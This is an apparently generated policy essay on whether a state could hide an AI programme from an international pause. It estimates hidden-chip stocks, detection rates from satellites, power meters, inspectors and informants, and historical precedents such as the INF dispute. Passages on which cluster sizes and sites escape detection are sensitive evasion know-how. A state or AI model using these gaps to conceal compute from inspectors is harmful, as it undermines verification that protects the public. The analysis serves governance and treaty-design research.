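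The AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, audits work only if the United States and China know where the chips are, so the two countries track down existing chips and put inspectors in the chip factories.

Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the two governments would trace most of the others through the customer records of the companies that designed and made them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The estimate comes from the group behind the Plan A scenario, a little of which Alexander wrote himself. The group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, if it hid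 the other 1.5 percent and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could.

One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese attempt. The secret programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development. The branch implies that the programme would reach superintelligence around 2044, whereas an open race would have got there about a year after the pause began. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the programme stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10 percent. Because this figure also depends on avoiding detection, it isn't the probability that breakout takes less than a decade.

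The 1.5 percent and the 500,000 chips don't seem to match, because 1.5 percent of 200 million is 3 million. One explanation is that the percentage refers to China's chips alone, as Astral Codex Ten says in one place, which would imply a Chinese stock of 33 million. A better explanation is that 1.5 percent is close to a worst case. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with an 80 percent range, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million chips in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million chips. The median estimate was 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance of being caught. The 500,000 chips in the branch are within the range but only a third of the median.

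The time a secret programme would need depends heavily on how many chips it has. Gan's square-root rule can roughly estimate this effect if we compare a secret programme that uses all its chips for research with an open one that uses 100 million.

| Hidden chips | Share of 200 million | Pace relative to the open programme | Time to make one year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 7% | 14 years |
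| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 12% | 8 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 17% | 6 years |

The first row closely matches the scenario's date of about 2044. The other two rows give less than a decade, so under this rule "more than a decade" is right for the 500,000 chips in the branch but not for the full 1.5 percent. The forecasters' own model is more detailed than this table and may well give a different answer. The rule is also uncertain. If progress were proportional to compute, even a programme with 3 million chips would need more than 30 years.

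### Testing the assumptions

A state might be able to hide half a million chips, since smugglers have already moved about that many past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute. However, evading an export control is easier than evading an agreement under which inspectors search for missing chips and both governments have promised to help. A hidden stock would also quickly become a smaller share of total compute. Chips that made up a third of China's compute in 2025 would be about 0.3 percent of the world's in the scenario's 2029.

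Age would reduce the stock of chips further. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a ten-year programme would have to replace most of its chips while inspectors watched the factories. The five-year figure is one person's impression, and a careful violator could store spares or run its chips gently, but the figure still counts in favour of the long estimate.

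A secret programme could catch up faster if knowledge diffused to it from the leader. With no outside help, a programme with 500,000 chips and 7 percent of full pace would need about seven years to close a six-month gap. With the diffusion rate from the first table it would need 19 months, because in Gan's equation a follower absorbs a rival's knowledge at the same speed however few chips it has. That is probably too generous, since a new training method is of limited use to a programme that lacks the chips to apply it. But a thief who copied the weights of the leader's best model would close most of the gap at once. When the gap is small, the security of the leader's laboratories may therefore matter more than the number of hidden chips. Lab security offers less protection against a programme trying to get beyond the frontier, since the leader has no model that advanced to steal.

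The long estimate also depends on when the agreement starts. Plan A starts about a year before AI can automate machine-learning engineering. A member of the group has written that secret programmes would be much more worrying if the pause began after that point, because the violator would have less left to do and better AI to do it with. An agreement that started earlier than Plan A would be safer.

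A secret programme might not need to do all its work on hidden chips. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Plan A fills the world with audited data centres and robots, and that a state which had secretly built a slightly better AI could use it to plan the seizure of some of them. The hidden chips would then only have to produce the plan. The same participant preferred dismantling the chip industry, which would leave a violator much less to seize. The group replied that 100,000 hidden chips give little advantage under Plan A but might give a large one in a world that had given up its other chips.

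A reader of the group's blog objected to the estimate of less than 10 percent for a different reason, suggesting that China might count the agreement as a success just for slowing the United States, whatever happened to the secret programme. That gives China a reason to sign but little reason to cheat, because it would get the same slowdown by complying.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

So far the hidden programme has used the algorithms of the day it began. Better ones would let it do more with the same chips. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor r each year, a task that takes N chips today will take

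N ÷ r^t

chips after t years. At 3x a year, a task for 100,000 chips needs about 11,000 after two years. At 10x a year it needs 1,000, which would fit into a small building.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 percent range of five to 14 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. A factor of 10 is outside this range, but is worth considering if AI systems come to do much of the research themselves.

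The evidence on whether a ban on algorithmic research would slow this down is mostly opinion. One commenter on Plan A doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset said to make its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, but the paper is too vague for them to fully reconstruct what the company did. By the time American and Indian regulators get anywhere in discussing it, rival companies have probably copied something like it. He was more confident that governments could control chips and factories, because these are physical objects.

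The last column of the next table shows the effect of his factor of two. It gives the time until 500,000 hidden chips could do the work that 100 million do at the start, assuming the violator obtains every improvement.

| Algorithmic progress | Chips needed after two years for a task that takes 100,000 today | Time until 500,000 chips match 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year, slowed by half (1.7x) | 33,000 | 9.6 years |
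| 3x a year | 11,000 | 4.8 years |
| 10x a year, slowed by half (3.2x) | 10,000 | 4.6 years |
| 10x a year | 1,000 | 2.3 years |

If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, the hidden programme would match a full-scale effort in about five years and complete the remaining year or so of progress soon after. Halving the pace of algorithmic research would bring the delay back to most of a decade. The long estimate for Plan A therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress as well as on finding hidden chips.

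The table probably overstates the danger, because some improvements help only on large clusters. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is even roughly right, a programme with few chips would gain much less from new methods than frontier developers do, and would also struggle to discover its own. But the estimate is another unsupported opinion, and basing a treaty on it would be rash.

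Plan A deals with the problem partly by making research public, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that everyone will soon have. But the secret programme can read the papers too, so the scenario tries to keep algorithms nearly unchanged while letting compute grow, because new chips in an audited data centre don't help a hidden one. Critics replied that publication attracts good researchers, who like their work to be read, and a member of the group behind Plan A conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

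Other critics would restrict publication, as the United States has long done with nuclear weapons research, and admit only researchers with security clearance. That might slow the field as a whole, but it would do less to stop the United States and China, because the proposal puts each country's officials in the other's laboratories. As another commenter observed, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also worried that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

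### Where the uranium comparison fails

Iran's 5,060 permitted centrifuges would have supplied about as much separative work in the last month of a breakout as in the first, because enriching uranium does not make centrifuges better at it. In Gan's model of an AI race, by contrast, the same number of chips yields ten times as much progress at the end as at the beginning. An outsider who assumes a secret AI programme will keep its early pace will therefore expect it to finish later than it does, and most of the error will come in the final months, when there is least time to correct it.

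Estimates of how long a state would need to build a nuclear bomb can also share the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of U-235, though analysts may dispute the exact amount. AI has no agreed threshold for dangerous capability, and the choice of threshold can matter as much as any technical input. Gan shows this for two countries that pause as equals, where a violator needs to gain a decisive lead. If a lead equal to the first six months of a full-speed race is enough, a violator that starts two years into the pause needs 1.71 months. It needs 3.86 months for a 12-month lead and 6.52 months for an 18-month lead. Neither Gan nor anyone else can say which of these leads would be decisive.

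A country that wants to make a bomb usually has to produce its fissile material first, and other states watch for that. Millions of AI chips already exist, so a state that wants to cheat on an AI agreement only has to leave some of its chips out of its declaration. The closest nuclear parallel is Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. Once a state has such a stock and nobody else knows where it is, the number of declared centrifuges no longer determines the breakout time. Every AI agreement would begin with the same uncertainty about hidden chips.

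Possessing chips is also weaker evidence of cheating than possessing highly enriched uranium. Few civilian activities need uranium enriched to 60 percent, so a state that makes it raises suspicion. The chips that train a frontier model are also used to answer customers' queries and run safety experiments, which an agreement would normally allow. Inspectors can estimate the most a state could do by counting its chips, but they cannot tell whether it is cheating without knowing what the chips are computing. AI breakout estimates based on hardware alone are therefore more pessimistic than nuclear ones, unless inspectors can see inside the data centres.

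An AI breakout estimate has to be redone as methods improve, because a better algorithm reduces the computation a secret programme needs. A limit on chips that was adequate when the parties signed may therefore be too loose a few years later. In uranium enrichment, by contrast, physics fixes how much separative work goes into 25 kg of weapon-grade U-235. A better centrifuge only does that work faster, and inspectors can see that the machine has changed. A better algorithm is harder to detect, because it can reach a hidden data centre as a short file or in someone's head.

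The supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment and material. Iran learned to build its own centrifuges, and many countries have uranium in the ground. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. According to Astral Codex Ten, only a few factories can make them, run by firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Inspectors at these sites could cut off a secret programme's supply of new chips, which nobody managed to do with Iran's centrifuges. China would have to consent, since some of the factories are its own, and inspections would not stop a secret programme from using chips that left the factories before the inspectors arrived.

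## How long a secret AI programme could stay hidden

A secret programme that would need more than a decade to overtake a paused leader is dangerous only if it can stay hidden for most of that time, but one that could do so in six months needs to stay hidden only that long. The same delay in detecting a programme could therefore be harmless in the first case and disastrous in the second. Nobody has measured this delay for AI, so analysts can only model it, work out what each method of detection would reveal, and look at how long states have hidden other forbidden programmes.

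### A constant chance of discovery

The simplest model gives investigators the same chance of finding a programme every month, however long it has been running. Gan uses this model. If findings arrive at an average rate of r a month, then

chance of discovery within t months = 1 − e^(−rt)

average time until discovery = 1 ÷ r

At a detection rate of 0.05 per month, investigators would find 45 percent of secret programmes within 12 months and 70 percent within 24. A programme would stay hidden for 20 months on average. Half would be found within 14 months, but the average is higher because some would stay hidden much longer, including one in twenty that would still be secret after five years.

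The rate of 0.05 is an illustration, not an estimate. It is close to the highest rate that the two governments in Gan's example would pay for, about 0.056, but that maximum depends on the payoffs he chose.

The chance of discovering a secret programme in time depends heavily on how fast the violator moves. In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to overtake the leader, which gives the leader a 45 percent chance of finding out in time, before allowing for any response delay. If the follower waits two years before cheating, it needs only 5.74 months, and the leader's chance falls to 25 percent. A programme with 500,000 hidden chips that needed 14 years would almost certainly be discovered before it finished. Even at a detection rate of 0.01 per month, investigators would have an 81 percent chance of finding it.

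### Why the rate would change

The more people know about a secret programme, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 in 20,000 chance each month of exposing it, whether by defecting, talking or making a mistake. A programme known to 1,000 people then has an exposure rate of 0.05 a month and lasts 20 months on average. With 5,000 people, the rate is 0.25 and the average is four months. With 100, the average is almost 17 years. The 1 in 20,000 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, which people who work together do not. Even so, a single exposure rate clearly cannot describe programmes of every size.

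The more chips a secret programme uses, the more power, cooling, building work and suppliers it needs, which gives investigators more to find. Better algorithms would make such a programme easier to hide over the years, because it would need fewer chips.

The rate of detection probably rises as a programme gets older. Staff leave, machines need replacing, and analysts can compare this year's satellite images with last year's. Weak evidence also accumulates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows this for a data centre whose owner has declared that its chips only answer users' queries. The method looks for the pattern that training produces in power readings taken at least twice a second. An innocent data centre has a 1 percent chance of triggering the test in any five-minute window. The training runs that are hardest to detect trigger it several times as often, but still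 too rarely for one window to prove much.

Suppose a secret AI run triggers the test in 3 percent of windows. After a day, the meter would have recorded about nine alarms, compared with three at an innocent site. After a month, the totals would be about 260 and 86, and chance could no longer explain the difference. The method needs a meter at a known site, so it cannot find a hidden site.

The detection rate also changes with technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear programmes, and in its model the chance of detection depends on whether the tools for finding them are more advanced than the tools for hiding them. The chance is 50% when the two are equal. It approaches 100% as the finding tools gain the advantage and zero as the hiding tools do. An estimate that was right when an agreement began could therefore be wrong five years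 later.

The table compares the constant rate with two alternatives. The rising rate starts at 0.02 and increases by 0.005 every month. In the mixed case, half the programmes are careless and have a rate of 0.10, while the others are careful and have a rate of 0.01. The numbers are invented.

| Months since the start | Found at a constant 0.05 | Found at a rising rate | Found in the mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
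| 6 | 26% | 19% | 25% |
| 12 | 45% | 45% | 41% |
| 24 | 70% | 85% | 56% |
| 60 | 95% | over 99% | 72% |

A rising detection rate helps against slow programmes but not fast ones, because investigators find fewer programmes in the first six months. When some programmes are careless and others careful, investigators find the careless ones early, and after two years about 90 percent of those still hidden are careful. By then, the chance of finding any of them in the next month has fallen to about 2 percent. Catching several violators quickly therefore doesn't mean that a government will soon catch the rest.

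A programme with hundreds of thousands of chips has to keep its machines running and its staff quiet for years, so its chance of being detected in a given year seems likely to rise as it ages. For a small programme, the care its managers take may matter more than its age.

### From suspicion to a finding

Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both governments can see it. Real evidence is usually ambiguous, and the detection lag ends only when a government has enough evidence to act.

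Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that the other state is cheating. They then learn that several of its best AI researchers have stopped publishing and moved to the same town. They judge this to be five times likelier if the state is cheating than if it is not. The odds of cheating were 1 to 9 and are now 5 to 9, which is a probability of

5 ÷ (5 + 9) = 36 percent

The evidence is fairly strong, but the state is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. Few governments would abandon a treaty on those odds, although many would ask for an inspection.

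A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 74 percent, and a third to 93 percent. If such signs appeared every six months, the analysts would first become suspicious after six months but would not be nearly sure until 18 months. By then, a follower that could overtake the leader in a year would already be ahead.

This arithmetic works only if the signs are independent. A satellite image and a power reading may both come from the same harmless factory, and two informants may have heard the same rumour. If, given the first sign, the second is only 1.5 times as likely when the rival is cheating as when it is complying, the probability of cheating rises to only 45 percent.

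Finding no evidence also makes a secret programme less likely, but how much less depends on how likely investigators were to find one if it existed. If they would detect 45 percent of secret programmes within a year, a year without a finding lowers an estimated 10 percent chance that a programme exists to about 6 percent. If they would detect one in ten, the estimate falls only to about 9 percent.

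### Counting chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of detecting a violation, grouped by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, informants, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without its rival's permission, but it needs permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining methods, which track a chip's location or report how its owner uses it, require changes to the chips. Wasil and colleagues consider no method foolproof alone, but they expect each to cover some of the others' weaknesses. Three independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of finding a programme would together have a 66 percent chance.

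Chip accounting subtracts the chips that investigators can locate from the number that factories have made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave around a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

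Plan A's forecasters are more hopeful, since tracing 98.5 percent of the same stock would leave only about 300,000 chips untraced. But they disagreed among themselves about secret programmes while writing the scenario, and *Additional Research for Plan A* describes their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, similarly try to estimate the largest undeclared nuclear stockpile or production effort that could escape detection. A similar limit for AI may be more useful than the average time to detection, because it shows how fast a programme could advance if nobody ever found it.

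New chips are easier to follow than old ones. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours this kind of tracking over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Tracking can show that chips are missing, but not where they went or whether anyone is using them. Some will have broken, and others will seem to be missing only because the records are wrong.

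### Satellites and power data

Satellites are best at finding large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what facilities of different sizes would reveal if nobody tried to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | What distinguishes the site from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, since hospitals and supermarkets use similar cooling |
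| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing |

Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10 MW comes from a single experiment, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state trying to conceal a site could hide a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

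According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW. The 500,000 in the Plan A branch would need about 650 MW, though newer chips do more work for the same power. A programme of that size would be far above the threshold if it were on a single site. Splitting it across many sites would make each one harder to recognise, but would require more buildings, suppliers and people.

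Satellite images can show that a data centre is growing, but not the chips inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognise the main halls, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment of sites above 50 to 100 MW, and follow their construction over months. In one case in the United Arab Emirates and another in Tennessee, the images did not match what the companies had announced.

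Epoch AI, which uses satellite images to map American data centres, admits that its map has gaps. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it as saying that sites below 100 MW are less likely to attract attention but could add up to a lot of compute. Even a perfect analysis of a building might not reveal who rents the chips.

Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of 10 MW would still give investigators a reason to look at a site. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above that size worldwide, few enough to check one by one. At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres and millions of other businesses with similar power use.

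### Inspectors, informants and researchers

Nobody outside a data centre can tell what its chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore concludes that states need each other's cooperation to check rules on computation. Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, install cameras and meters, and rerun part of the work the operator says it did. If doubts remain, they can ask for the power to be cut. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten consider known chips manageable and expect hidden chips to defeat an agreement first.

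Inspectors also need a reason to visit an undeclared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, and the other member may not refuse. No country has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at declared organisations such as OpenAI, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. For covert projects, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective. Both could start work immediately, whereas many technical methods still need development. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

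A whistleblower can reveal facts that satellites miss, such as the purpose of a building. Scher suggests anonymous channels, cash rewards and asylum for the informant's family. His model is an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an engineer in a secret state programme would run a much greater risk than an American banker. Large rewards would also attract false reports, so investigators would need other evidence to confirm an informant's claims.

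Monitoring researchers could help expose a secret programme because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them and ask what they have worked on since the ban. Lie detector results might give inspectors a reason to look further, though scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening.

Monitoring researchers can help expose a secret AI programme because such a programme currently needs experts as well as chips. But AI may take over the experts' work. The programme would then need only chips, and far fewer people would know about it and might reveal it. Monitoring researchers is therefore most useful if an agreement starts before AI can do most of the research.

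Research also needs fewer chips than training does. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. A violator would still have to test its ideas at a larger scale, since many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If it used a monitored cluster for those tests, inspectors could look for undeclared training methods. They could also test the state's public models for improvements that its permitted work did not explain.

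### Would states simply cheat?

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its researchers often hear the objection that China, or any other state, would sign an agreement and then start a secret project. They reply that such a project would be hard to hide because it would have to evade several kinds of monitoring at once. Inspectors would track the chips, intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, and auditors inside the AI companies would check that research had stopped.

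MIRI accepts that some chips would escape. One of its researchers guesses that the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents and would fall as the chips wore out. A large state could easily watch the 500 most important AI researchers, and the same MIRI researcher thinks algorithmic progress might drop to a third of its present rate if those 500 stopped working on frontier AI.

MIRI argues more broadly that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would have the political will to spend billions of dollars on verification and accept very intrusive inspections. If they still had doubts about a rival, they would demand more access and might threaten force. On this view, states that made a serious effort could verify more than today's methods allow.

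This is a good reply to the claim that verification is technically impossible, but a weaker one to a government that must decide now, because neither Washington nor Beijing currently holds the belief that would produce such an effort. MIRI's upper guess of 500,000 chips equals the secret stock in the Plan A branch, so verification could work as well as MIRI expects and still leave enough chips for a programme that rivals would have to take seriously. Such a programme would probably be slow, and MIRI's case depends on finding it within years, not months. MIRI also admits that the longer an agreement lasted, the less anyone would know how far a hidden project had got.

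### How long past programmes stayed hidden

States have hidden large military and nuclear programmes before, some for many years. The dates in the table are approximate. The start is usually when construction began, and discovery is the year when the outside world learned of the programme or a rival government obtained clear evidence of it.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Lag | Means of discovery |
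|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2001 | 2002 | 1 year | An exiled opposition group and intelligence agencies |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | 1979 | 1983 | 4 years | American satellites |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence |
| Uranium enrichment, Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War |
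| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |

Some of the starting dates are open to dispute. Iran says it began Fordow in 2007, and it argued that it had no duty to declare Natanz while the plant was still being built. The Soviet biological programme was older than the table suggests, but the treaty banning such weapons did not take effect until 1975.

The average lag before detection is about six years. If the chance of detection were the same every month, that average would imply a monthly chance of about 1.4 percent. Investigators would then find only 15 percent of programmes in the first year, a third of the share they would find at 5 percent a month.

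These cases are not a random sample. The table cannot include programmes that are still secret, so the true average time to detection may be longer. But historians pay more attention to serious failures than to small violations that inspectors stopped within weeks, which makes the table's average too long. Six cases are too few to tell which error is larger.

Inspectors rarely discovered secret nuclear facilities themselves. Baker examined how the IAEA learned of undeclared facilities in four countries and found that in three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, it relied mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. Iran told the agency about its Fordow facility shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that those governments knew. In Iraq, the fourth country, inspectors had unusual powers that the UN Security Council granted after the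 country's defeat. An AI inspectorate could not count on such powers and would probably depend on national intelligence agencies too.

The two Soviet cases show how long a government can suspect a violation without being able to prove it. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the wider weapons programme, but Moscow kept to its account of the outbreak until President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. The Krasnoyarsk radar was too big to hide from satellites. Its location breached the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. A state with a suspicious data centre could just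 as easily say that the centre was serving customers.

In some ways, an AI programme should be easier to find than these were. Satellites are much better than they were in the 1980s, and a frontier data centre needs a lot of power.

But the historical detection lags include years of construction. Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and the Krasnoyarsk radar were all discovered before they began operating, so even a lag of several years did not give the violator a working facility. A state that had kept some of its existing chips out of its declaration could start research almost at once, so the same lag would do far more harm to its rival.

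The record suggests that a determined state could hide a forbidden programme for years, but it doesn't provide a reliable rate for AI. That possibility is worrying for an agreement that would fail if the other side cheated undetected for six months, but less so for one like Plan A.

### Why a state might refuse better monitoring

Monitoring that detects cheating sooner may also help an enemy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. As War on the Rocks summarises it, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. If one state needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer restraint.

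Gan's model counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so it leaves out this danger. In the model, a government would accept free monitoring that raised the rate of discovery from 0.02 to 0.05 a month and so cut the average lag from 50 months to 20. A real government might refuse it because of what the inspectors would learn.

The danger is greatest when satellites and spies cannot establish whether a state is cheating and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. An August 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI verification compares missile silos with fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. A data centre falls between the two because it is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers,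 train models and do military work. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites its intelligence services use.

Better technology does not automatically solve this problem. According to the article, software good enough to detect a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government would also have to consider what its rival could later learn from stored reports using more capable AI.

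The article proposes designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected state can check what the inspectors collect and keep. It calls this "filterability" and treats it as unproven against a hostile state.

Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the flow of data in and out of each group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Harack and colleagues propose simple verification devices inside each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. That centre could test claims about a computation without revealing the computation's contents to either side. They designed their proposals for difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and military use of the chips.

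Nuclear history partly supports the optimists. Baker notes that almost every country has told inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. They allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones, so trust in a limited system may make a stricter one possible. But disclosing a base's location reveals less than disclosing the work inside a data centre would, and states accepted these nuclear measures over decades.

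Privacy-preserving methods could reduce the conflict between secrecy and inspection, but they would not find an undeclared site, because they work on chips that inspectors already know about. Most are also not ready. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, Scher and Thiergart would often make up for the missing technology with more physical access, which is what a government worried about its secrets would be least willing to grant.

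## What happens between discovery and an effective response

A state can still gain from a violation after its rival discovers it. Iklé (1961) argued in *After Detection* that a government thinking of breaking an arms agreement weighs both the chance of getting caught and what would happen next. Even near-certain detection will not deter a government that expects to discourage, dodge or absorb the reaction. Iklé was writing about a proposed ban on nuclear tests, but his argument applies to any agreement that the injured party has to enforce itself.

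*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's doubt that most reactions would frighten a determined violator. He thought world opinion was weak because people soon forget. Sanctions would worry a cautious government more than a reckless one, and the injured state might drop them if they interfered with its other policies. Iklé divided military responses into restorative measures, which put the injured state back where it would have been without the agreement, and punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than it would have been without the agreement. He thought restorative measures deterred poorly because a violator gains if nobody notices and otherwise only returns to its old position, or as he put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures deter better, but the injured state has to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous competition.

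A state that restarts its own AI programme after a rival cheats is taking a restorative measure. How well this deters cheating depends on how dangerous the violator thinks the resulting race would be. In Gan's payoffs, a violator that sets off a race loses 1.5 of the 2.5 units that a kept agreement was worth to it, which is a real penalty. A government that saw little danger in racing would lose almost nothing, and Iklé's objection would apply in full.

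### Finding a breach in time to respond

According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if American officials could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, used this standard to defend the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988. When the Senate considered START in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should be able to spot patterns of smaller violations.

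Under this test, the same inspections may be adequate for a government that can respond in a month and inadequate for one that needs a year. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and a rival's secret programme moves at half the leader's full speed. The programme would close the gap in 12 months. If the leader needs five months to respond, its inspectors have seven months to find the programme. If the leader needs ten months, they have only two.

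People also disagree about which violations are significant. In 2010 the State Department told Congress that Russian cheating on New START, the successor to START, would not matter much because American nuclear forces were so large (The Washington Times, 2010). Smith, who drafted a critical report on the treaty for members of the Senate intelligence committee, disagrees in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020). He objects that ten warhead inspections a year, covering 2 to 3 percent of Russia's force, could not verify a limit of 1,550 warheads.

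Smith was more worried about what the treaty allowed. START had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, based on what it had carried in tests. New START counted only the warheads actually loaded, so Russia could legally keep missiles partly empty and fill them in a crisis. Smith cites an estimate that put this reserve at a third of Russia's missile warheads, and the American reserve was larger. He accepts that Russia appeared to comply, but points out that a state that could legally add so many warheads had little need to cheat.

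No government has said what would count as a militarily significant breach of an AI agreement. A training run slightly above a cap probably would not count, but half a million hidden chips probably would, even though their owner might need years to do anything dangerous with them.

### Eleven years over one missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia, which inherited the treaty, broke it with a cruise missile called the 9M729. The dispute shows how long each step can take, from the first sign of a breach to the response.

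Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty let a party fly a missile more than 500 km from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a mobile launcher on land.

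| Date | Event | Years since the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests | 0 |
| Late 2011 | American officials conclude that the missile may breach the treaty | 3 |
| May 2013 | They raise it with Russia | 5 |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia | 6 |
| December 2016 | Russia evidently deploys the missile | 8 |
| December 2017 | The United States announces sanctions and permitted research on a missile of its own | 9 |
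| October 2018 | Trump announces withdrawal | 10 |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends | 11 |

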